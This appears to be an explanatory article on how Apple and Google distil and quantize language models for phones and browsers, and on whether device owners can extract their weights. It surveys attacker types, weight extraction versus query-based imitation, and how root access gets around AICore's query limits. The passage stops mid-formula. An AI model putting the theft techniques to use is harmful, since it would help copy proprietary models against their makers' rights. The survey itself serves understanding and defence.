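# Distilling large AI models onto phones, and whether the weights can be extracted

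## Language models on phones and who might copy them

An on-device language model runs on a phone or laptop instead of on a company's servers. Apple and Google both make such models and put them on their customers' devices. To make a useful model that small, a company trains it with the help of a much larger one and then compresses it, which usually lowers its quality somewhat. Once the model is on a phone, the phone's owner may be able to copy it.

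### What is in the file

A language model is a long calculation that uses a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters. The software splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies these lists by one large table of weights after another. The last step produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the weights by starting with random values and repeatedly adjusting them slightly, over a huge amount of text, until the predictions are good. The architecture specifies which tables there are and the order in which the calculation uses them. It is short compared with the weights, and for many models it is public. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can run the model on any machine with enough memory, without help from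 the company that trained it.

The size of the file is therefore the number of weights times the bits used for each. Three billion weights take 6 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, and 0.75 at 2 bits. Reducing the number of bits is called quantization, and it works by rounding: a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values and a 2-bit weight only four. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so that the model learns to work with coarse values. Apple used it for its current models. In *Gemini Nano on Android*, a talk by two Google employees, Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) put the smallest useful models at about 1 gigabyte and the ones Google ships at 3 to 4. Phones have little room for more. Llama-3-8B, an openly published model with 8 billion weights, fills 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and an ordinary smartphone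 has at most 24 gigabytes of working memory, which the model has to share with everything else, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *TZ-LLM*.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. These outputs may be written answers or the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The probabilities contain more information than text alone because they also show which other words would have done nearly as well. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) describes the phone-sized members of Google's Gemma 4 family as distilled in this way. The teacher stays in the data centre, so someone who extracts the weights from a phone gets only the student.

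### What phones and browsers carry in late 2026

Apple built its current models, the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), in collaboration with Google and introduced them in June 2026. Apple lists two that run on the device and three that run on servers. The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 3 billion parameters for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced keeps 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. It runs only on what Apple calls its most capable chips. Other companies' apps can also use the on-device model, through a programming interface that Apple introduced in 2025 (Apple, 2025).

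Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which had reached over 140 million devices by April, according to Google (2026). Three versions are in use, and which one a customer gets depends on the hardware. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists version 2 on phones such as the OnePlus 13 and the Galaxy Z Fold7, and version 3 on the Pixel 9 and 10, the Galaxy S26 and the new Googlebook laptops. Version 4 runs on four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported those seven phones in August, and the list had not grown by November.

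Google built Version 4 on Gemma 4, an open model whose weights anyone can download. A thief can therefore start with a closely related model and would need to steal only the changes Google made to it.

On Android phones, a system service called AICore downloads, updates and runs Gemini Nano. Apps send it prompts and get back answers. They all share one copy of the model and never handle its file. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes an architecture in which AICore is isolated from most other software on the phone and has no direct internet connection, so it downloads the model through a separate open-source component. Google presents these measures as protecting the privacy of the user's data. They also keep other apps away from the weights, but they were hardly designed to stop the phone's owner from copying them.

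Gemini Nano also runs in the Chrome browser, which Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, called its widest-reaching deployment. Desktop Chrome downloads the model automatically on machines that are fast enough, which annoyed some users when they noticed it in the spring of 2026. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reported that the installed model takes about 4 gigabytes and that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes free before it starts the installation. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* says Chrome uses the model to summarize pages, help with writing, organize tabs and warn about scams. The desktop deployment matters for security because desktop owners, unlike phone owners, normally have administrator rights from the first day.

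All of these models come from the maker of the operating system or the browser, but developers can also put a model they choose inside an app. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the small published models available for this, and notes that developers can fine-tune them (train them further on their own data) for jobs like financial analysis or operating a phone's screen. Adding a model to an app no longer takes a large company. *Less Is More* (2026) traces the development of Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game with a local language model, through its complete history of 204 recorded changes over five days, about 90 of which involved the model.

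Apple or Google decides how the phone stores and isolates the weights of a system model, but when a model is inside an app, the app's developer decides whether to protect the weights at all. If the app uses an unmodified copy of an open model, the weights contain nothing secret, but a fine-tuned model may be the most valuable thing its developer owns.

### Why makers accept the exposure

Keeping the model on a server would avoid the problem, but the makers have several reasons for putting it on the phone, and they mention privacy most. A prompt handled on the phone never reaches a server, which matters when the prompt is a bank statement or a private message. The model also works without a connection. Each request costs the company nothing, so a developer can afford to use the model for small, frequent tasks such as proofreading a message. However, the model takes up storage and uses battery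 power on the user's phone. Muntenescu and Gaymond said that ten or twenty uses a day are no concern for battery life, but that running the model nonstop drains the phone fairly quickly.

Speed is a less dependable advantage, because a local model avoids the trip over the network but the phone has to do the arithmetic. On a development board with a Rockchip processor, Wang and colleagues needed 164 seconds to read in a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on the ordinary processor cores. The board's neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for model arithmetic, did this step 12.5 times faster. A phone maker who wants a responsive assistant therefore has to put the weights where the accelerator can access them, which limits where the maker can hide them.

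Model makers limit what can be copied from a phone by keeping their strongest models on servers. Apple sends demanding requests to its server models, and Google offers app developers a hybrid mode that uses a cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable.

### The owner as the adversary

Most phone security protects the owner from thieves, malicious apps and network eavesdroppers, but a model on the phone has to be protected from the owner. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker owns the device and fully controls it. Such an attacker can potentially see the code, parameters, memory and intermediate results of the calculation (white-box access), whereas a customer of a cloud model sees only the answers.

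A cloud provider can also count requests and cut off a customer who sends suspiciously many. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, says that a model on the user's device has no such protection, so an adversary can query it without limit. That is slightly too strong for Gemini Nano, because according to Google's documentation, AICore gives each app a quota and refuses requests from apps running in the background. But the software that enforces these limits runs on the owner's phone, so an owner who takes over the operating system can bypass them.

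Encrypting the model file doesn't fully protect the weights either. The chip has to compute with the real weights, so under ordinary encryption the phone must first decrypt them, which leaves a readable copy in working memory. Wang and colleagues start their design from this problem. Film studios have had the same trouble with copy protection for decades, because a home player must be able to show a film that its owner is not supposed to copy. Phones with the same version of a model also hold the same or nearly the same weights, so the maker has to keep out every owner, while one successful extraction produces a copy that anyone can pass on.

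### Four attackers, ranked by access

Theft is one of several dangers for on-device AI. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works and sorts the attacks into six families, including theft, fooling a model with crafted inputs, tampering with it and draining the battery. About a quarter of the attack papers and about half of the defences concern intellectual property. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides theft further by where the attacker looks: in the app's files, in the device's memory, in the hardware's traffic and physical signals, or in the model's answers. Ranking these kinds of theft by how much access the attacker needs helps in judging how exposed a given model is.

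An attacker who downloads public software packages needs the least access and doesn't have to own a phone. App stores distribute packages to everyone, so models inside apps are the natural target. The attacker unpacks the packages and looks for model files, which may be readable as they are or may be encrypted or scrambled.

An ordinary app without special rights is in some ways worse placed to copy a model. Android and iOS confine each app to its own files and memory, so it cannot directly read the weights of a system model. It can query that model through the official interface and collect the answers. It may also learn something from hardware it shares with other programs. One study in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues used the timing of shared cache memory to work out a model's architecture. To get the weights themselves, a malicious app would first have to exploit a flaw in the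 operating system.

If malware succeeds, it gains root access, meaning full control of the operating system, which phone owners often get by jailbreaking. An attacker with root access can read the phone's storage and nearly all of its working memory. The main exception is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the main operating system cannot read. Much of the research on protecting phone models assumes an attacker with root access, because this covers both curious owners and successful malware.

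An attacker with a laboratory can also measure the phone's power use or electromagnetic radiation, or tap the connection between its processor and memory. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone, the TEE technology on most phones, does not require memory to be encrypted. Zhou and colleagues exclude attacks through hardware signals. A defence that holds under these assumptions stops a root user but might fail against a competitor with a well-equipped lab.

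### Extraction and imitation

Someone can copy a model in two quite different ways. Weight extraction means obtaining the model's stored numbers, exactly or almost exactly. An exact copy computes the same thing as the original on every input, and the thief can inspect it, change it and train it further. Imitation by queries is a form of distillation in which the copier collects the answers of someone else's model to many questions, without the owner's consent, and trains a new model on them. The new model has different weights, may have a different architecture, and resembles the original only on the kinds of input the questions covered.

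Research on imitation developed around cloud services, where an outsider can get only the model's answers. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), an early large study of models in mobile apps, instead assumed an attacker who holds the phone. Which defences help depends on the attacker's access. Encryption and protected memory do little against imitation, because the model still has to answer its users. Limiting the number of queries does nothing to stop someone who can read the model file.

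In practice an attacker can mix the two. The one that Zhou and colleagues describe sees only disguised weights, and combines them with the public model from which the victim's developer started and with a small set of answers from the victim, typically less than 1 percent as large as the original training data. The aim is a surrogate model, a working copy that performs about as well as the original. They count the attack as successful when

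accuracy of the surrogate ≥ accuracy of the original − δ,

where δ is the loss that the attacker is willing to put up with. If the original gets 90 percent of a test right and δ is 2 percentage points, a copy that gets 88 percent is a success, however much its individual weights differ from the real ones. For someone who wants to put the model into a rival product, that is probably good enough.

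## How a large model trains a small one

Apple and Google use the same basic technique as someone who imitates a model by querying it, but they have better access to the teacher model. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's written answers. A company that runs the teacher can also read the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, and can have it grade text the student model wrote. Each kind of access allows a different form of distillation.

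### Learning from probabilities

Suppose a passage in the training text begins "She put the letter in the" and the next word is "envelope". Ordinary training then makes "envelope" more probable and every other word less probable, including "drawer", which would also have fit. The model has to learn from other passages that "drawer" is a good continuation.

In distillation, the teacher reads the same passage and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how evenly it spreads them:

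pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Take a vocabulary of only three words, and a teacher that gives "envelope" a logit of 4, "drawer" 2 and "fire" 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the logits are halved first, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order hasn't changed, but "fire" now has more than five times its former share, so it has a real influence on what the student learns.

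The student produces its own logits for the same position, and the same temperature softens them. The usual measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It is zero when they agree everywhere. Many training runs combine it with the ordinary prediction loss:

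loss = α · T² · KL(p‖q) + (1 − α) · (−log q(real next token)).

The second term uses the student's probability at temperature 1. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the teacher and the real text. Multiplying by T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the teacher's influence on the weights by a factor of roughly T².

Suppose the student still rates "envelope" and "drawer" equally, and gives "envelope", "drawer" and "fire" logits of 3, 3 and 0. At temperature 2 its probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The divergence from the teacher is about 0.10, or 0.41 after multiplying by T². Training moves each logit in proportion to the difference between the two models' probabilities, so it raises "envelope" and lowers "drawer" by nearly equal amounts and hardly changes "fire". Distillation stops lowering "drawer" when its probability reaches the teacher's 0.24, whereas ordinary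 training on this one sentence would keep lowering it towards zero.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used images of handwritten digits to show how much a student can learn from the small probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. Their large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when they also trained it to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It must have learned the shape from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on other digits, such as an 8 or a 5 that looked slightly like a 3.

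In language, unlike with digits, several next words are often plausible, so a teacher's probabilities contain useful information even at temperature 1. But there are too many probabilities for anyone to store them all. Apple's previous generation of models had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). At two bytes per probability, the teacher's full output for a single token of text takes 300 kilobytes. Apple distilled on about 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the full output would take about 420 petabytes. A company can instead run the teacher alongside the student and discard the probabilities after use, or it can keep only a few of them. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the second approach, in which Google sampled 256 tokens at each position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities and treated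 all the others as having probability zero.

Matching probabilities also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens. If the teacher treats "envelope" as one token and the student splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared directly. The simplest solution is to give the student the teacher's vocabulary.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

A model with 3 billion weights can't reproduce a much larger one everywhere, and the choice of loss affects which errors it makes. The divergence above, with the teacher's probabilities in front, is the forward KL. Swapping the two gives the reverse KL:

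KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to an output that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for giving a lot of probability to one that is unlikely under the teacher. For example, a teacher might assign probability 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a bad one. A weak student might only be able to spread its probability evenly over all three, or put 0.96 on one good continuation and 0.02 on each of the others.

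| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even spread (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| One good option (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL gives a lower loss to the student that spreads its probability evenly, which will produce the bad continuation a third of the time. Reverse KL gives a lower loss to the student that puts most of its probability on one good continuation and very little on the other. For a phone assistant that rewrites emails, there is an argument for reverse KL, because losing one good phrasing does little harm, whereas a nonsensical sentence is a visible failure. The drawback is less variety, which matters more if users ask for ten different birthday messages.

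The example is exaggerated in one respect, because even a small model could output any three probabilities for a single position in a text. Its limits appear when the same weights have to handle millions of different contexts, and the trade-off is harder to see there. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried several divergences and found that the best one depended on the task.

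### Learning from written answers

A simpler method doesn't use the teacher's probabilities. The company collects a large set of prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards bad answers where it can check them, and trains the student on the rest as ordinary text. This works without a shared vocabulary or access to the teacher's internals, so it is also the method open to an outsider who can only send queries.

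Each answer is only one of those the teacher might have written, so the student gets less information per token. Sampling several answers to each prompt recovers part of the lost information. The method is powerful for difficult tasks because the teacher can write out its reasoning before the answer. A student learns little about arithmetic from "the total is 84" alone, but it can learn to produce the intermediate sums if the teacher writes them out.

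Apple's 2025 report gives several examples. To teach its models to read charts, Apple had a language model invent data and write code to plot them. It then gave the chart and data to a teacher model, which wrote questions and answers for the students. For images that require knowledge of science or medicine, Apple searched its web collection for suitable pictures and again had a teacher write questions and answers. Apple also used its own captioning model to generate more than 5 billion image captions. It checked synthetic text, such as code and mathematics, for correctness "wherever possible".

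Filtering of this kind only removes the teacher's errors. The student will make others, and the training data contain no examples of how to recover from them. If a student trained on flawless solutions gets the third step of a problem wrong, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data. Small models make more of these mistakes, and in a long chain of reasoning one mistake may make all the later steps wrong.

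### Grading what the student writes

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers to prompts, including their mistakes. The teacher computes the probability it would assign to each token in an answer. Training then makes the student less likely to produce tokens that the teacher rates as much less probable than the student did.

The comparison for one token can be as simple as log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. If the student gave a digit a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −4.1. If the teacher gives it 0.7, the score is about +0.15. A wrong digit in the third step of a solution therefore gets a strong correction at that digit. Because the student produced the tokens, the negative of this score, averaged over its writing, is the reverse KL divergence. On-policy distillation in this form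 therefore tends to produce a student that avoids bad continuations but has less variety in its output.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but in its simplest form it gives one reward for a whole answer, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. That reward doesn't show which of several thousand tokens caused a failure, whereas a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

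Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from the written answers of larger Qwen models, then trained one version by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation. The scores are percentages on AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

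| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's written answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did best on all three tests with a tenth of the computing time. The 1,800 hours don't include the time spent making the teacher, so the saving is real only for a company that already has a strong one, as Google does. The model in the first row is the starting point for the other two and had less training than either, so the comparison doesn't show that written answers are a poor method. A fairer test would have trained the first-row model on written answers for another 1,800 hours.

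The Qwen team also gave each student 64 attempts per problem and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0 percent and on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3 percent, a difference of one problem. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning may have only made the student more reliable at what it could already do, while the teacher taught it something new.

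### How Apple trained its 2025 phone model

Apple's 2025 report is the most detailed public account of how a phone maker distilled a model it shipped. The teacher model had an unusual origin.

Apple first trained the phone model, a dense model with roughly 3 billion weights, in the ordinary way on about 14 trillion tokens. It then made the teacher from this model by a procedure called sparse upcycling. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which holds a large share of the weights. In every second layer, Apple turned this block into 64 parallel blocks, called experts. In the standard form of the procedure, the experts begin as copies of the original block and gradually diverge as training continues. A small added component, the router, selects a few of them for each token. Apple trained the enlarged model on 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data.

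Apple doesn't give the teacher's size. If about two thirds of the phone model's weights were in feed-forward blocks, a common proportion, making 64 copies of half of those blocks would give a teacher of about 60 billion weights. Each token passes through only a few of the experts, so running such a teacher takes far less computation than its size suggests.

Finally, Apple kept the first 90 percent of the phone model's training, which had used no teacher, and redid the last 10 percent, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with a distillation loss from the new teacher.

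Apple says this procedure cut the cost of training the teacher by 90 percent. That is plausible, because a teacher trained from scratch would presumably have needed about as much text as the student's 14 trillion tokens, and this one needed 1 trillion, or 7 percent as much. Apple also says that producing the teacher's logits became much more efficient, which matters because the teacher has to process 1.4 trillion tokens.

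Apple had trained its first generation of models differently the year before. According to Gunter and colleagues (2024), the company started the phone model by pruning a 6.4-billion-parameter model, which means removing whole parts of a trained network, and then used distillation for the entire run of 6.3 trillion tokens. The student's target at each position was a mixture of the real next token and the teacher's most likely token, with 90 percent of the weight on the teacher's token. This discards the teacher's smaller probabilities, but Gunter and colleagues still credited distillation with gains of about 5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and about 3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The pruned starting point added between 0 and 2 percent.

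The 2025 procedure needed no pruning because the student was already a trained model of the right size. Apple says the procedure also "boosted the performance" of the phone model but gives no scores, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from the teacher rather than from more than twice as much training text. Apple also doesn't give the temperature or the exact form of the loss.

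In this pipeline, both the teacher and the student were Apple models, and the teacher was an enlarged version of the student trained on somewhat more text. A student could learn much more from another company's frontier model.

### What Apple gets from Google

In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). "Based on" could mean anything from running Gemini under another name to training new models on Gemini's answers.

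MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, summarizing a March report by the technology publication The Information, says that Google gave Apple "complete access" to Gemini in Apple's own data centres and that Apple may use it for distillation. Apple can have Gemini perform tasks and write out its reasoning, then train smaller models on both the answers and the reasoning. It can also modify Gemini itself. Apple has reportedly had some trouble because Google tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which is not always what Apple needs. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* gives the same account and remarks that Apple is paying for what Chinese AI companies allegedly do in secret.

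Training a small model on a large model's written reasoning teaches it to write similar reasoning. Its internal calculation can be quite different, and more or less has to be, because it has only a small fraction of the weights. MacRumors therefore goes too far when it writes that the smaller models learn Gemini's internal computations, as does The Decoder when it writes that they arrive at their answers in the same way as Gemini.

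Apple's own statements are narrower. On the page introducing the third generation in June, Apple calls the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". It says that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, and that it then used supervised fine-tuning on example answers and several stages of reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention distillation or say who made the common foundation. Apple also mentions training on cloud TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, but this is weak evidence about the new arrangement because Apple had already trained its 2025 server model on 8,192 of them.

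Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists the same day that Apple had trained four models, including both that run on the device, on proprietary data with reinforcement learning. He said they were also "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). The transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* has "outwards" instead of "outputs", evidently a slip, but otherwise agrees on this point. Subramanya did not include the largest server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, in that description, and said only that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models.

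This is the best evidence that Gemini helped to train the models on iPhones. It amounts to distillation in the broad sense, although Subramanya didn't use the word. The phrase "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini" is MacRumors' own summary, but it has since been attributed to him, for example in *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That article also describes all five models as distilled from Gemini, which goes beyond what Subramanya said about Cloud Pro.

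Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying at the same event, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." His statement is compatible with the previous one despite the apparent contradiction, because a student trained on Gemini's outputs is a separate model with its own weights, and Google doesn't offer it to anyone.

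It remains unclear which form of distillation Apple used. "Outputs" may mean written answers, as in the March reports, or the probabilities behind them. With complete access to Gemini, Apple could use either, and could also have Gemini grade text written by the smaller models. One clue from outside Apple is the vocabulary of AFM 3 Core Advanced. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested the model on a Mac without opening any of its files and found that it uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Apple's own vocabulary had 150,000 entries a year earlier. According to Google's report on Gemma 3, that model has the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as Gemini 2.0.

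Apple would not have needed to change its vocabulary just to train on Gemini's written answers, but it would have had a good reason to if it wanted to match Gemini's probabilities token by token. The vocabulary would also have changed if the "common initial foundation" came from Google, or if Apple had preferred a larger vocabulary that covers many languages well. Simon's finding makes probability matching seem somewhat more likely, but it is far from established.

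In June, Apple promised a technical report with more details "later this summer", but none seems to have appeared by late October. Simon noted on the 25th that Apple had not even published a model card for Core Advanced, the short standard description that usually accompanies a new model. It is therefore also unknown whether Apple still makes an enlarged teacher from its own phone model, as it did in 2025, and uses Gemini only for the later stages, which would fit the word "refined".

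### Where Gemini Nano comes from

Google's position is simpler because it owns both the teachers and the students. The first Gemini Nano came out in December 2023 in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google trained both by distilling larger Gemini models, according to its technical report on the original Gemini family. At the time, Nano was a closed model.

Since then Google has brought Nano closer to Gemma, its family of open models. In 2025 it released Gemma 3n, a model for phones. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* says that the same architecture "also powers the next generation of Gemini Nano". Anyone could therefore study the design of the coming Nano in an open model months before the phones arrived, although a shared architecture doesn't imply shared weights.

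That design includes a second way to get a small model from a larger one, which Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* calls MatFormer, after Russian matryoshka nesting dolls. The larger version, E4B, has 4 billion "effective" parameters, roughly the number that must be in fast memory while the model runs. It contains a smaller version, E2B, with 2 billion. Google trained both at once, so that a subset of E4B's weights also works as a complete model. In distillation, by contrast, the student has its own weights and learns from a finished teacher. The two techniques can be combined by having a teacher supply the training targets for both sizes. Google's guide captions an illustration of the nested design "MatFormer in Nano V3", which suggests that the third version of Nano used it as well.

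Google built version 4 on Gemma 4 itself, which made the connection closer still. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) identifies Nano 4 Fast with Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full with E4B. The smaller model, Fast, runs three times as fast as Full, but Google recommends Full for complex tasks that need more reasoning.

The current Nano was therefore made in two steps. Google distilled the phone-sized Gemma 4 models from a larger model, if Android Authority's description is right, and then adapted them for Android. Chou and Chang (2026) don't name the larger model in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*. They promise that code written for Gemma 4 will work on Nano 4 phones without changes, and that Nano 4 will bring "additional performance optimizations", but they don't specify whether these alter the weights or only the software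 that runs them.

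## Fitting the model into a phone's memory

A newly trained student model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes. That is too much for most phones, so the maker compresses it. Apple uses 2 bits per weight, which reduces a model of that size to 0.75 gigabytes.

The phone's working memory also has to hold the operating system and every open app. On an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes, a single app can use at most 5.3, according to *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026). The openly published Llama-3.1-8B did not fit within that limit even at 4 bits per weight. Eight billion weights at 4 bits should take 4 gigabytes, but the model takes up 5.5, presumably because the tables that translate between tokens and lists of numbers stay at 16 bits. The app limit doesn't apply to a model that is part of the operating system, but the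 memory it occupies is unavailable to apps, and the phone starts closing background apps when memory runs short.

### Reading every weight for every token

A model that fits may still be too slow. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, trace this to a difference between reading and writing. While a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens together. Each weight it fetches from memory serves hundreds of tokens, and the speed of the arithmetic sets the pace. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again for every token. It then spends most of its time waiting for memory. This puts an upper limit on the writing speed:

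tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token.

If a phone's memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, a 6-gigabyte model can generate at most 10 tokens per second, and a version quantized to 0.75 gigabytes can generate at most 80. In theory, quantization therefore speeds up a model by the same factor that it shrinks it.

Shahir (2026), in *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance*, measured the effect of weight encoding on the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU, in an M1 Mac, using language models of 28 and 51 million weights. Whenever a model ran on the Neural Engine, the memory traffic per token was within about 5 percent of the size of its weights. Storing most of the larger model's weights in 2 bits instead of 16 cut the traffic nearly sixfold, from 103 to 18 megabytes, but the time per token fell only from 2.1 to 0.9 milliseconds. Some of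 the work evidently doesn't shrink with the weights, though that work probably matters less in a model with 3 billion weights.

Speculative decoding, which Apple uses on its devices, also reduces how often the phone has to read the model's weights. A much smaller draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all of them in a single pass. If three predictions in a row are right, the phone gets at least three tokens from one reading of the main model's weights.

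Fetching weights also uses most of the energy. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from working memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. At that rate, reading 6 gigabytes would take 1 to 2 joules per token, and a 15 watt-hour phone battery would be empty after roughly 28,000 to 55,000 tokens. These figures describe an older generation of chips, and current phone memory uses less energy, but reading a model's weights at 2 bits still takes only an eighth of the energy it takes at 16 bits. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, and because a phone has no fan, it slows its processor down when it gets too warm.

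### Training with the rounding built in

The easiest way to quantize a model is to round its weights after training. At 8 bits this usually does little harm, but at 2 bits the errors become large enough to ruin many models. Quantization-aware training usually gives a more accurate model.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* gives the formula Apple used for its 2025 phone model. During training, the model calculates with a rounded version of each weight W:

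W̃ = s · (clamp(round(W / s + z), q_min, q_max) − z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values. The clamp raises anything below q_min to q_min and lowers anything above q_max to q_max, so the result is always one of the four whole numbers that 2 bits can encode. The zero point z shifts all the values up or down.

With q_min = −2, q_max = 1 and z = −0.5, the possible results are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times s. Suppose s is 0.02. Dividing a weight of 0.013 by s and adding z gives 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, which rounds to 0. Subtracting z and multiplying by s then gives 0.01. A weight of −0.004 becomes −0.01. A weight of 0.07 gives 3, which the clamp lowers to 1, so the weight becomes 0.03, less than half its original value.

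A larger scale would treat that last weight better and most of the others worse. Apple lets training find the compromise by making the scale depend on a learned factor f:

s = f · max|W| / q_max,

where max|W| is the largest weight in the table, ignoring its sign. If the largest weight is 0.07 and f is 1, the scale is 0.07 and the four values are ±0.035 and ±0.105. Nearly every weight then becomes 0.035 or −0.035, and the other two values go to waste. Lowering f to about 0.29 gives the scale of 0.02 from the example, which suits the many small weights at the expense of a few large ones. Each table has its own f. At 2 bits, training is unstable if f starts in the wrong place, so Apple first estimates a cut-off c that reflects the bulk of the weights and not the outliers, and starts f at c / max|W|.

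Rounding causes another difficulty for training, which works by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A small change in W usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the calculated effect is zero and training would never change anything. Apple uses a standard method called the straight-through estimator, which calculates the effect as if there were no rounding. Training keeps a precise copy of every weight, where small changes can accumulate. For example, with a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.018 rounds to 0.01, but after enough small increases it reaches 0.021 and rounds to 0.03. The phone needs only the rounded values, so Apple can keep the precise copies.

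Apple also found that training was smoother, with fewer sudden jumps in the loss, when it used the balanced set of values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 instead of −2, −1, 0 and 1. The second set uses whole numbers but extends twice as far on the negative side as on the positive. Apple also switched off weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, because the decay would have crowded the weights onto the two inner values.

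A company also has to decide how much of the training should include rounding. With too little, the model has no time to adapt. With too much, it learns less overall, because the straight-through estimator gives only approximate and rather noisy corrections. Earlier work had found 10 percent of the training steps to be best in some setups. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, ran hundreds of experiments at Apple and found that the best share grows with the amount of training. They fitted the formula

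best share = exp(−6.73 / ln S),

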